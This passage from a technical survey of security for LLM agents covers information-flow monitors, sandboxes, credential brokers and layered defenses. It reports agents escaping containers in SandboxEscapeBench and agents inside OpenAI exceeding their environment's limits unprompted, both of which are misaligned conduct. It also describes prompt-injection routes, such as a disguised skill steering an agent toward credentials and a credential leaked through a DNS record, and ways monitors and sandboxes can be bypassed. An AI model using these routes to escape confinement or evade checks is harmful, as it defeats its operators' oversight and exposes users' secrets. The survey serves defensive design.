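where i is T only if both i₁ and i₂ are T. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Because nobody can tell which parts of its input a model used, FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the input.

Without a further step, one untrusted email would make everything afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the planner. If a user asks for a summary of three emails in a Slack message to a colleague, the task runs like this:

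1. The planner, whose input is still trusted, calls the tool that reads the emails.
2. FIDES stores the untrusted emails in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarize the variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable, which is also untrusted.
4. The planner asks to send the second variable to the colleague. FIDES fills in the text and checks the labels before the message goes out.

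The policy for the last step can require that the choice of tool and recipient be trusted, while allowing untrusted text in the message. It can also require that every recipient be on the summary's list of permitted readers. An email could still cause the quarantined model to write a false or empty summary, but it could not redirect the message.

Some tasks depend on the content of the data. For example, if the planner should create a calendar entry only when an email contains a meeting request, it has to know whether the email contains one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may accept that answer because an attacker can influence only one bit. The planner then passes on the meeting's details in a variable without reading them.

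FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent sends a message only when a confidential report contains bad news, sending the message reveals the news, regardless of its contents. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because a stricter rule would ban nearly every public action after the agent had read anything confidential.

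Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful attacks, while FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. The zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful, which the researchers judged harmless or misclassified after examining each one. They had also labeled as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that AgentDojo's attacks use. In a real installation, somebody has to assign the labels without knowing where the attack will come from, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right.

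### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent. The figure is a difference in percentage points, with both agents under similar policy checks. Averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 61% without checks and 50% with them. FIDES's completion rate with checks was therefore about 34 percentage points lower than the basic agent's without them.

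Two of the studies can be compared on the 21 Slack tasks without attacks. The results for FIDES and the basic agent are averages over five runs.

| Design | Models | Completed without policy checks | Completed with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | GPT-4o | 19.6 | 4.2 |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 13.4 | 10.0 |
| CaMeL | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4, Sonnet 5 | 13 to 17 | 4 to 6 |
| ELBA | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4, Sonnet 5 | 14 to 18 | 8 to 10 |

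The last two rows come from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which introduced ELBA. The two studies used different policies, so the table is a poor way to rank FIDES against the others. For example, FIDES's policy allowed some Slack messages even after the agent had read untrusted text.

CaMeL's policy checks clearly reduce task completion more than its unusual way of planning does. Garby and colleagues found something similar on the banking tasks, where turning on the checks halved CaMeL's completion rate. Stronger models help with only part of the problem. With OpenAI's o1, which made fewer mistakes with variables, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 points. But CaMeL with much newer models still completed at most six of the 21 Slack tasks under its policy, because the policy blocks actions the other tasks need, however good the planner is.

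Many of the lost tasks require what the policy forbids. In several banking tasks, the user tells the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the monitor can't distinguish from a prompt injection. In about 43% of tasks in both the banking and Slack environments, the right action depends on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. The loss of usefulness will therefore vary greatly with the work. It may be small for an agent that forwards summaries, but could be large for an assistant that people use to act on their mail.

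Costa and colleagues suggest that a planner that knows the policy could look for a permitted way to reach the goal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) combines this idea with asking the user questions.

### Agent libOS: rights held by the runtime

The actions an agent can request change as it installs skills, writes its own tools and starts sub-agents. *Agent libOS* (Yingqi Zhang, 2026) separates what an agent can request from what it is allowed to do. Each agent process has capabilities that name a resource and the operations permitted on it, and the runtime stores these capabilities where the model cannot change them. A new skill may show the model a tool for publishing code, but installing the skill doesn't give the agent permission to publish.

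For a request r from process p, the runtime requires

allowed(p, r) = live ∧ capability ∧ task limit ∧ approval ∧ budget ∧ typed operation.

Here ∧ means "and", so every condition must hold. The process must still be running and hold a matching capability, and the operation must fall within any limit set for the current task. A fixed policy or a person must approve the operation, but a person's approval cannot replace a missing capability. Enough of the budget must remain, and the request must go through one of the runtime's defined operations.

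If the operation sends data out, the runtime also checks the data's labels against a destination list that the agent cannot edit. Suppose an agent has the capability to upload code to a company's repository, and the changes include a confidential file. The runtime still blocks the upload unless the repository is cleared for confidential data. For some destinations, a person can approve a one-time release of that exact content, but the file remains confidential for every later request.

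The checks are built into the operations that access files, networks and other resources, so they apply equally to built-in tools and tools the agent writes itself. Sub-agents receive no more rights than their parent, and restoring an old checkpoint does not restore revoked rights. But an agent with the capability to run an interpreter or another native program can still bypass the monitor, because that program can start Git with the user's full rights. Zhang recommends stronger isolation for anyone who cannot accept this risk.

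In a scripted test suite, Agent libOS completed all 33 tasks, allowed none of 119 unauthorized effects, and refused none of 119 permitted ones. With a real model, it completed all 12 long workflows safely. Of another 30 runs, which compared two ways of showing tools to the model, 26 were fully correct. Zhang designed these tests and used one model configuration, so the results show that the mechanism works as intended on known cases. They are weaker evidence about attacks than AgentDojo results would be, and they can't be used to compare Agent libOS with CaMeL or FIDES.

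### Agenra: one report, one recipient, one attempt

Labels can mark a text as public and capabilities can permit an agent to send email, but on their own they don't specify that the agent should send this text to Alice once. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such tasks. In its main example, an agent has to take the public fields from a private report, look up Alice's address and email her the result.

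Each value in Agenra has a label (s, C, t), where s is the value's sensitivity, C is a set of categories such as credentials, and t indicates whether the value's origin is trusted. The agent works with references to stored values, so it cannot submit one text while claiming to use another.

| Call | Result | Sensitivity | Trusted origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = Read() | The private report | Confidential | Yes |
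| s = Sanitize(r) | Its public fields | Public | Yes |
| d = Lookup() | Alice's directory entry | Public | Yes |
| a = Extract(d) | Alice's address | Public | Yes |
| o = Other() | Unrelated outside text | Public | No |

Agenra combines labels by the rule

(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂).

The result has the higher of the two inputs' sensitivities and all the categories of both, and its origin is trusted only if both inputs' origins were. The email tool accepts only Public data. For Send(body = s, recipient = a), the combined sensitivity is max(Public, Public) = Public, so the call passes this check. If the agent puts the original report r in the body, the combined sensitivity is max(Confidential, Public) = Confidential, and Agenra refuses the call.

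The outside text o is also Public, so a check on sensitivity alone would let the agent send it to Alice. A separate origin rule requires that the body come directly from Sanitize. Agenra restricts the recipient similarly, with an empty slot in the policy that only the designated directory lookup can fill. The agent may send only to the address in that slot. If a second lookup returns a different address, the slot becomes invalid for the rest of the task.

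The user's and the application's permission lists both allow one send. Agenra counts the attempt before the email tool runs, because the tool can report a failure even after sending the message. The application can also require a person to approve the exact call.

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public fields to Alice | Allowed | Every check passes |
| Original report to Alice | Refused | The body is Confidential |
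| Public text from another source to Alice | Refused | The body did not come from Sanitize |
| Public fields to any other address | Refused | The address is not the one in the slot |
| Second send, even after a failure | Refused | The one attempt is gone |
| Edited fields with the earlier approval | Refused | The approval was for a different text |
| Identical fields, produced again, with the earlier approval | Refused | The approval was for the earlier stored value |

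Policy writers can easily overlook a requirement, as this policy's history shows. The original version had no origin rule, so it would have allowed five calls that agents proposed in live trials with text that did not come from Sanitize. The new rule blocks all five, but it checks only the step immediately before the send, so an agent could still run hostile text through Sanitize and mail the result. Shivakumar and colleagues show that one more rule closes this gap, but policy writers have to notice the gap before they can add the rule.

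In trials with the original policy, fixed attacks made an unprotected agent send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs with a Qwen model and in one of 20 with a Hermes model. The agent never sent it when protected by Agenra or by a simpler handwritten guard. The attacks still reduced completion to five and ten of 20 tasks, with or without a guard. In other trials, with Claude models, the planned attacks failed even without a guard, so those trials show no security benefit.

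### How a wider permission can break a workflow

People who maintain an agent revise its permissions as its work changes. When a permission runs out after use, even a more generous version can stop a legitimate task. Suppose an agent may delete two files, A and B, once each. Agenra searches the permissions in order and uses the first one that fits:

| | First permission | Second permission | Delete A, then B |
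|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Delete B once | Delete A once | Both succeed |
| After | Delete A or B once | Delete A once | B fails |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission, and the second doesn't cover B. The wider policy also lets the agent delete A twice, which the old one did not.

A better rule for choosing which permission to use would not always help. Suppose one permission allows deleting A or B, another allows deleting A or C, and each can be used once. The agent first deletes A. If the monitor uses up the first permission, a later deletion of B fails, and if it uses up the second, a later deletion of C fails. Each sequence is possible if the monitor makes the right choice, but it has to choose before the second request arrives.

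Agenra therefore compares the old and the new policy over whole sequences of calls. If Adm(P) is the set of sequences that a policy P admits, a revision P′ preserves existing workflows when

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′).

Shivakumar and colleagues tested 51 revisions, including 24 reorderings of a policy with four permissions. The rest were additions, removals and other edits. Agenra certified all 21 revisions that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that lost at least one. It also certified a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised a free quota from five messages to ten. Because the researchers wrote the 51 revisions themselves, nobody yet knows how often the method would succeed on ordinary maintenance.

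A certificate doesn't show that the new policy is safe. For example, raising the report's send limit to two preserves every old workflow but also allows a second email. Agenra can search for such unwanted sequences separately, but the search time grows quickly, from less than a second for sequences of up to six events to about two and a half minutes for up to eight.

### What the four designs still trust

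| Design | Policy and declarations | Code | Sanitizers and approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Policies for sensitive tools; labels on what tools return | The interpreter, its label tracking and the loop around it | Any step that relaxes a label |
| FIDES | Policies for tools; labels on data; tool descriptions | The planning loop and the wrappers that attach labels | Restricted answers that a policy accepts; any classifier used to upgrade a label |
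| Agent libOS | Capabilities, task limits, the list of destinations and the declared effects of each operation | The runtime, Python, the database and the host's operating system | The person who approves an operation or releases data |
| Agenra | The task's rules; declared tool effects, sources and dependencies | The Python code that translates policies and passes on calls; Lean's compiler and runtime | Sanitize, any scanners and the person who approves a call |

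Agenra's proofs cover its core, which is written in Lean, but that core can check only the information it receives from the surrounding Python code. In one test, a tool for batch operations had declared fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. The barrier between the agent and the monitor is only a convention within one Python process, so any code in that process could bypass it.

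The designs also rely on the planning model to different degrees. FIDES permits consequential calls as long as the planner's input is trusted, so a planner that misunderstands the user can still delete the wrong file. Agenra assumes that the agent may deliberately propose forbidden calls. Its rules for the report would hold even then, but someone has to write such rules for every kind of task.

### Harm assembled from acceptable steps

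*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintenance task in which an agent reads a "deployment check" value from a local file and puts it in a DNS record, part of the public directory that translates internet names into addresses. The value is actually the server's API credential, and an outsider can read it in the record. Reading a file and updating a DNS record are both routine, so a monitor that judges each call separately has no basis for refusing either one.

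FIDES would stop the update if someone had labelled the credential as private, because the label would follow the credential from the file to the record. But FIDES requires an agent that handles data through variables, which OpenClaw and most other agents don't do. AGATE compares content instead, so it works with existing agents. When an agent reads a file or a web page, AGATE stores hashes of short stretches of the text, along with their source. Before a call sends data across a protected boundary, AGATE checks the call's arguments for the same stretches. An operator can also list protected files in advance, so that a rule applies to them before the agent opens them.

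A separate check determines who authorized the call. Permission can come from the operator's settings or from an approval that the harness reports, but never from a sentence in a document. Each approval covers one exact set of arguments, expires, and allows a limited number of uses. AGATE also records the target of each call and requires new approval when the agent repeats an operation on the same target, even with different content. AGATE makes all of these decisions without a language model.

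Zhang and colleagues connected AGATE to OpenClaw, OpenCode and DeepSeek Harness without changing the agents' code. AGATE can refuse calls at some connection points but only record them at others, so how much it can prevent depends on the agent. Its trusted base includes the code for each connection, the operator's settings, the stored records, and the parts of the harness that report calls and approvals. On a personal computer, the operator and the user are usually the same person, so the settings offer no protection against harmful instructions from the user.

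Comparing content, unlike labeling variables, can miss text that the agent has altered. When an agent rewrote a value before sending it, the stretches of text no longer matched and the call passed. The method also blocks legitimate work, because many ordinary tasks copy text from one place to another. Six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios contained at least one refusal. Matching longer stretches would probably cause fewer false alarms but miss more altered text, and matching shorter ones would do the reverse. AGATE's authorization check still applies when the content check misses something, but it cannot help if the operator has already permitted the update. Actions that a correct policy permits can also do harm.

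## Sandboxes and the operating system beneath them

Once a monitor lets a shell command run, the command can start other programs without further tool calls for the monitor to check. A sandbox still confines those programs. In most sandboxes the host's kernel enforces the limits, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape them.

### From system-call filters to virtual machines

The lightest techniques use features that the kernel already has. A system-call filter lists the operations a process may request, and the kernel refuses the rest. Seccomp, the usual filter on Linux, can stop a process from loading code into the kernel, but it cannot filter by file name. To restrict access to files, engineers add Landlock, another Linux feature, or a namespace, which gives a process its own view of part of the system, such as the file tree, the running processes or the network. A process cannot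 open a file that is missing from its view. Control groups cap the memory and processor time a set of processes can use.

Codex uses built-in features of this kind on macOS, Linux and Windows. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that many developers have heavily customized laptops that take work to reproduce in a container, and that some of their tools run only on the host. Codex therefore runs commands in the developer's existing environment but restricts them. By default, a command can write only inside the workspace, cannot change the Git and Codex settings stored there, and has no network access. It can read nearly everything the user can, because compilers and build tools need files from all over the machine.

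A container combines namespaces, control groups and usually a system-call filter. It does not protect the processes inside it from one another. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security*, the documentation for its hosted sandboxes, warns that running a command under a separate user account achieves nothing, because every process has root (administrator) powers inside its sandbox. Cloudflare recommends a separate sandbox for each user or job.

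WebAssembly confines a single tool to its own block of memory and the functions that the harness provides. If none of these functions opens network connections, the tool cannot make any. IronClaw, a security-focused variant of OpenClaw, runs tools this way. Pirch and colleagues report that its tools can reach only the workspace and approved web addresses. These limits apply to tools that the harness calls directly, but not to those it reaches through a tool server. Ordinary shells and compilers are also hard to run in WebAssembly, so a coding agent usually needs another form of confinement as well.

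A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary process that handles most of the confined program's system calls itself. It makes only a limited range of calls to the host's kernel, so the confined program can't reach many of that kernel's flaws. The extra step slows system calls, and some programs don't work with a user-space kernel.

A virtual machine gives the strongest separation of these techniques. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for running small virtual machines, uses KVM, the part of Linux that lets it act as a hypervisor. Firecracker gives each virtual machine only a few virtual devices, such as a disk and a network card.

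| Technique | What it blocks | What it shares with the host | What joins the TCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call filter and namespaces | Forbidden operations, and resources outside the process's view | The kernel and any files left visible | The kernel, the rules and the program that applies them |
| Container | The same, for a group of processes | The kernel and any host directories the user adds | The kernel, the container software and its settings |
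| WebAssembly | Everything except the functions the host program provides | Usually the host program's process | The WebAssembly runtime and those functions |
| User-space kernel | Most direct use of the host's kernel | A limited part of the host kernel's interface | The user-space kernel and the host code it calls |
| Virtual machine | Direct use of the host's kernel | The hardware and the host's side of the virtual devices | The hypervisor, the virtual devices and the host code that serves them |

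Products described as sandboxes can differ greatly. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the head of the software company Coder, recommends a public taxonomy that scores the strength of each part of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A limit scores 1 if the confined process can ignore it. It scores 2 if software enforces it and the process cannot bypass it, but an operator could reconfigure it. It scores 3 if the kernel enforces it and nobody can lift it once it applies. Structural separation scores 4. The scale helps a buyer find out what a product enforces, but it rates the kind of enforcement, so a kernel with an unpatched flaw gets the same 3 as one without.

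### File limits need network limits

A sandbox that hides everything except the workspace from an agent still exposes the workspace, which may contain unpublished source code and a settings file with a key in it. If the agent also has an open network connection, one injected instruction could be enough to make it send both to an attacker.

Codex's default settings can allow broad file reading because the network is off. If a developer turns the network on to download a package and leaves the reading rule unchanged, the agent can send any file it can read off the machine. Blocking the network doesn't prevent all harm. OpenAI points out that an agent could alter a code formatter installed in the workspace, which the developer's editor might later run outside the sandbox. Git often ignores the directory that holds such packages, so a review of the changes may miss the alteration.

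Egress control works best when it refuses every destination except those on a short list. Where the check happens also matters. OpenClaw's developers first checked each web address before fetching it, but the harness looked up the hostname once for the check and again for the fetch, and the answer could change in between. They moved the decision to a proxy, a program that makes connections on the harness's behalf and can check the actual destination as it connects. OpenClaw's routing layer, Proxyline, sends the harness's traffic to this proxy. Because Proxyline runs inside the harness process, some plugin code and other programs that the agent starts can still connect directly. To prevent that, the sandbox has to block all outbound connections that don't go through the proxy.

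Even a short list of allowed destinations can be too broad, because an agent that may use a messaging service to reach the user's colleagues can probably also use it to reach a stranger. Pirch and colleagues therefore suggest limiting which accounts a skill can contact, as well as which servers. They also recommend applying the same rules to browsing, email, messaging and shell commands, so that an attacker blocked on one channel cannot switch to another.

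### Credential brokers

Agents often need secrets, such as access tokens, to use services. Cloudflare gives the example of a coding agent that clones a private repository using a URL that contains a token. Git saves the URL in the repository's configuration. When the agent runs the project's tests, every package they load can read the token because the code all runs in the same sandbox. Passing the token through an environment variable or command argument is no safer.

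A credential broker keeps the secret outside. In Cloudflare's version, it works like this:

1. The program in the sandbox sends its request without a credential.
2. A handler outside the sandbox intercepts the request and decides whether to allow it.
3. The handler adds the credential and sends the request to the service.
4. The program receives the service's answer.

The handler should add credentials only to encrypted requests, since otherwise they would cross the internet in readable form. A stricter design gives the program one fixed operation, such as "open a bug report", which runs outside the sandbox and returns only the result.

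A broker prevents an attacker from stealing the token and using it elsewhere later, but it does not prevent misuse while the agent is running. If the broker accepts any request to the code-hosting service, an injected instruction can make the agent delete a repository as easily as read one, so the rules in the second step matter as much as hiding the token. The broker also has to identify which sandbox and which user a request comes from. Cloudflare warns developers against treating a sandbox's name as proof of identity, and against reusing a saved copy of a sandbox for another user, because the copy may contain the first user's files and tokens.

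### NVIDIA's four recurring failures

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, spent six months testing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. Most were connected to a chat service. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes the failures the team usually found when it could exploit an agent.

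| Failure | What the testers gained | NVIDIA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| No control over who can use the agent | Use of another employee's credentials | Answer only named users, and match the agent's rights to those of the person asking |
| Tools that can run any code | Commands on the agent's machine | Avoid shell tools where possible, and isolate the rest |
| No egress control | A direct connection to the machine and a way to send data out | Refuse all destinations except a short list |
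| Secrets in plain text | Tokens from files, environment variables and command histories | Keep lasting secrets in a separate manager and give the agent short-lived tokens |

Egress control made the testers' work harder. Without a direct connection, they had to do everything through the agent, and they sometimes had to restart the session because it began refusing requests. They still obtained credentials, because the agent could read them and repeated them in the chat. Blocking other connections could not have prevented this, since the chat was a permitted channel. A broker would have helped, because the agent would never have had the credentials.

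The team also found that having a second model review commands gives limited protection. Such reviewers tend to approve installing a package or running a project's tests, which are normal steps in programming but can run whatever code the package or tests contain.

NVIDIA has an interest in this advice because it recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, alongside Docker, a widely used container system. But most of the measures in the table work with any sandbox, and Cloudflare gives similar advice about secrets.

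### The defaults in OpenClaw 2.0

TechSpot reports that OpenClaw 2.0 was released at the end of August 2026 with its sandbox still off by default. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, confirms this and adds that OpenClaw's new store for secrets does not encrypt them on disk. Anyone who accepts the defaults and adds no outer sandbox therefore has the model and every plugin in the TCB for their private files.

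Among other improvements in version 2.0, the harness now masks requests for credentials so that secrets don't enter the chat history or the model's input. This should prevent the leaks through chat that NVIDIA's team exploited, at least for secrets entered this way. It offers less protection against a hostile command, which runs under the same account as the harness and can probably read the unencrypted store. Users can instead connect a broker from the password manager 1Password, but they have to set it up themselves.

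The installer also stops a network installation that would leave OpenClaw open to anyone without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). That addresses the first failure on NVIDIA's list. Other new features are easy to mistake for protections:

- **Shared sessions** let an administrator decide who may read, suggest changes or take part. OpenClaw's developers say that these controls are not a security boundary.
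- **Incognito mode** keeps a conversation out of the usual transcript and memory files. The model's provider still receives every message, and tools can still write files and contact outside services.

Guided setup begins by searching the computer for the user's existing AI accounts and keys. This is convenient, but any program with the user's rights can also find them within moments of starting.

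Approval prompts are a poor substitute for a sandbox. OpenClaw's developers wrote before the release that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that users switch them off after a few minutes. A sandbox can let routine commands run without a prompt. But a general assistant is harder to confine than Codex because its work isn't limited to one project directory, and a strict default would break many of the tasks that people install OpenClaw for.

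### OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel

When the sandbox is on, the host's kernel is the main barrier. In autumn 2026, OpenAI showed that a model can find ways through it cheaply. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the automated run, which found 948 local privilege-escalation flaws in Linux that let an ordinary account gain root's control of the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per flaw.

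Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how agents built the exploits in stages. In mid-October, one group of agents selected the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group reported 2,308 possible bugs in that code within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated virtual machines. The last group wrote 1,169 working exploits for an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on. Several exploits used the same flaw, so the final count is 948. The agents also wrote a patch for each flaw.

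Human review was still necessary. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but 20 of those gained root through an unknown flaw other than the one the agents were supposed to test. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the intended flaw.

OpenAI also ran the system on an adapted version of a hardened kernel that Google uses for a bug-bounty program, and it produced 21 exploits for $32,936. The run on the ordinary kernel produced 948 but cost about 37 times as much, so the totals alone don't show how much hardening helped. Each exploit on the hardened kernel cost $1,568, not much more than on the ordinary one. A longer run might have found many more flaws, or it might have run out of them, since the hardened kernel exposes less code.

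### What the scan means for containers

A container's limits exist only in the kernel's records, so an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore namespaces, system-call filters and file permissions, and can access every other container on the machine. Alex Zenla, the founder of Edera, makes this point in LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI*. Edera sells hypervisor-based isolation, so it benefits from this argument, but containers do depend on the kernel in this way.

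Not all of the 948 flaws could be used to escape a container. OpenAI's agents started from an ordinary account on a desktop system. A container usually blocks some system calls and hides many devices, so a process inside it could not reach all of the flawed code. Nobody has published how many of the flaws remain reachable, but an attacker needs only one. If a container left 1% of them open, an attacker would have nine to choose from.

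Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, and all processes on the machine share them, including those in different containers. iTnews' *'Copy Fail' Linux privesc bug lay dormant in kernel since 2017* describes an earlier flaw that let an unprivileged process alter these copies. A compromised container could thus affect a program on the host, even though the program wasn't in the container's file tree. The kernel's developers fixed the flaw in April 2026.

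An agent can sometimes escape a misconfigured container without exploiting a kernel flaw. LinuxInsider cites SandboxEscapeBench, which tested nine models in 18 container scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both now well behind the strongest models, escaped about half the time, and the success rate reached 100% with some common mistakes, such as giving a container write access to the host's directories. Models have also sometimes exceeded the limits of their environment without an attacker prompting them, as SecurityWeek reports of agents inside OpenAI in July 2026.

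OpenAI recommends layered defences and names gVisor and Firecracker as examples. With gVisor, an attacker has to break through its user-space kernel first or find a flaw in the smaller part of the host kernel that gVisor still uses. This adds gVisor's code to the TCB, but it can put much more kernel code out of the attacker's reach.

### Virtual machines and patches

An agent that exploits one of the 948 flaws inside a virtual machine gains control of that machine's kernel, but the hypervisor still separates it from the host. The scan's result therefore supports moving an agent from a container to a virtual machine. It isn't evidence that virtual machines are secure, because the scan did not test whether a program could escape from one.

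A separate discovery that month showed that they also depend on the host's kernel. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found a flaw called PwnEscape and used it to get from a Firecracker virtual machine to root on the host. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, the flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which handles the packets that a virtual machine sends, and not in Firecracker or KVM. A virtual machine without a network card would not have exposed that code, so cutting an agent off from the network can also shrink the TCB.

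The demonstration ran Firecracker as root and without its "jailer", which normally confines the Firecracker process on the host. In a recommended setup, an attacker who took over that process would have had fewer privileges. Amazon said that its own cloud services were unaffected. The research cost less than $700 in model use, so attackers don't need a budget like OpenAI's to look for such flaws.

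Patching removes a known flaw if the fix reaches the right kernel. Containers use the host's kernel, so rebuilding a container's image doesn't patch the kernel, while updating and restarting the host protects every container on it. With virtual machines, the owner has to update both the kernel inside and the one on the host, and no change inside a virtual machine could fix PwnEscape.

Fixes also take time. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day scan and review, Linux developers had patched 61 of the flaws, prepared patches for 43 and were publicly discussing another 299. If these groups don't overlap, about 545 had no public fix or discussion. Distributions such as Ubuntu must then add each fix to their own kernels. Hackaday reports on another serious kernel flaw, which the kernel's developers fixed in mid-October. Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable to it on 31 October.

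That delay matters more now. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and OpenAI expects that even less capable models may be able to write an exploit from such a disclosure. It advises people to assume that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date system can become root. An agent that runs an attacker's commands in a container without a further barrier puts the attacker in a similar position, except for whatever the container blocks.

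The number of fixes is growing as well. According to TechSpot, recent versions of Linux up to 6.19 had around 500 reported vulnerabilities each, and version 7.2 had more than 1,500, most of them found with AI. Many of the bugs are old, and each fix removes one that an attacker could have found, so the increase does not mean that the kernel is getting worse. But a fix protects only machines that install the update and restart, so a laptop that its owner closes every evening without restarting can run an agent's containers on last month's kernel.

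## Security layers across the agent's lifecycle

To exploit an unpatched kernel through an agent, an attacker first has to get the agent to run the exploit. The attacker's text has to reach the model, change its plan, and lead to a tool call that the harness carries out. Engineers can put a check at each step, so an attack that gets past one check may still fail at the next.

Deng and colleagues propose five security layers, one for each stage of an agent's operation. *AgentWard* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers in more detail and presents a prototype for OpenClaw. All six authors also worked on the earlier paper, so *AgentWard* continues the scheme rather than independently supporting it.

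Other researchers divide the work differently. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes four layers, the last of which updates the others after incidents. It calls this design a theoretical blueprint. A literature review, *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026), also uses four layers and concludes that attacks move between layers, while many defences still protect only one component.

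### What each layer does and how it fails

The table follows AgentWard's design, which is broader than its prototype.

| Stage | What the layer inspects | What it can decide | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Skills, plugins, dependencies, settings and declared permissions | Whether to approve a component | Trust labels, warnings and a list of approved capabilities |
| Input | Messages, web pages, files and tool results | Whether to admit, rewrite or quarantine a text | Labels for origin and risk |
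| Memory | Changes to notes, summaries and workspace files | Whether to save a change, keep it for one session only or undo it | Approved changes and warnings |
| Decision | The proposed action, compared with the user's request | Whether to allow, rewrite or block it, or ask for approval | A risk level and a mark on approved decisions |
| Execution | The exact tool call, command or network request | Whether to allow, restrict or stop it | The outcome, for later checks |

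Each layer is designed to allow for the failure of earlier ones. An action approved at one stage must therefore still go through later checks, and a warning raised at any stage carries over and can make those checks stricter.

**Initialization.** A scan at installation misses skills that turn malicious through a later update. Deng and colleagues therefore propose that the system keep a fixed record of the approved state and compare everything the agent does afterwards against it.

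**Input.** Many filters judge one text at a time, so an attacker can evade them by spreading an instruction over several texts that each look harmless. AgentWard's design includes a check for such fragments. However, the prototype's input layer examines only tool results, so it would not check a hostile email that the user pastes into the chat.

**Memory.** Like an input filter, this layer can miss a false but plausible note. Deng and colleagues suggest saving hash-protected snapshots of the memory so that the agent can return to an earlier state. A hash can show that nobody has altered a snapshot, but not that its notes were true. Restoring a snapshot helps only if someone notices the poisoning and knows roughly when it happened.

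The decision layer needs a clear request to compare with the plan. If the request is vague, many actions will seem to fit it. Any model that makes the comparison also has to read the proposed action, which may contain the attacker's text.

During execution, checks on individual calls can miss harm that results from a series of routine steps, such as when an agent publishes a credential in a DNS record. A sandbox may contain the damage, but it doesn't fix a poisoned memory, which can cause the agent to make the same attempt in the next session.

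### Fixed rules and judgements by a model

Some of these checks give the same answer every time. For example, a program can verify a signature, reject a setting that grants too many rights, or refuse a system call. At the decision stage, Deng and colleagues suggest software that proves a plan never sends data from a certain directory to a certain network port. Other checks require judgement, such as deciding whether a paragraph in a document is an instruction or whether a plan serves the user's purpose. Deng and colleagues propose additional language models for these checks.

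Zhang and colleagues conclude that initialization and execution need deterministic enforcement, while the three stages in between benefit from a model's judgement. Their prototype only partly follows this division. A language model reviews the agent's responses at the decision stage, but the input layer checks for known phrases and markers. The execution layer checks for patterns of dangerous commands.

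A pattern is a fixed rule, but it gives weaker protection than a limit on what the agent can do, because it stops only the commands its author anticipated. A sandbox that forbids writing outside the workspace also stops commands that nobody anticipated. AgentWard's design includes least privilege and a monitor in the kernel, but the prototype's execution layer relies on patterns, so users would still need a sandbox beneath it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) similarly argues that other defences for OpenClaw can restrict what a component reaches or detect known attacks, but don't guarantee that the component does only what it declares.

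### A malicious skill and three of the layers

One of AgentWard's case studies begins with a skill that a user has installed. The skill's description looks harmless, but its files contain disguised instructions that steer the agent towards the user's credentials.

1. The initialization layer notices that the description doesn't match the content. Because the evidence is incomplete, it lets the skill load and records a warning.
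2. The user asks for help with an ordinary programming task. Under the skill's influence, the agent begins to plan reading a sensitive file, packing its contents and sending them to an outside address.
3. The decision layer compares this plan with the user's request and the earlier warning, and finds that the plan goes beyond the task.
4. The execution layer tightens the session's tool permissions and blocks the agent when it tries to read the file or run a high-risk command.

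The case shows that a warning too weak to block a skill can still be useful when it is shared with later layers. But it also shows how much those layers depend on the first one. If the skill had been better disguised and the scan had found nothing, the decision layer would have had only the plan and the request to go on, and the execution layer would have had less reason to tighten permissions, so both would have been more likely to fail.

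Shared warnings can spread mistakes too, since a false alarm at the start of a session makes every later check stricter.

In the other case study, a web page tries to plant an instruction in the agent's memory. The memory layer blocks the write, and the execution layer is there to stop the resulting command if the write gets through. Zhang and colleagues present only these two cases, without a benchmark. The cases show that the layers can work together, but not how often they would stop an attack or interrupt legitimate work.

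### What protects a security plugin from other plugins

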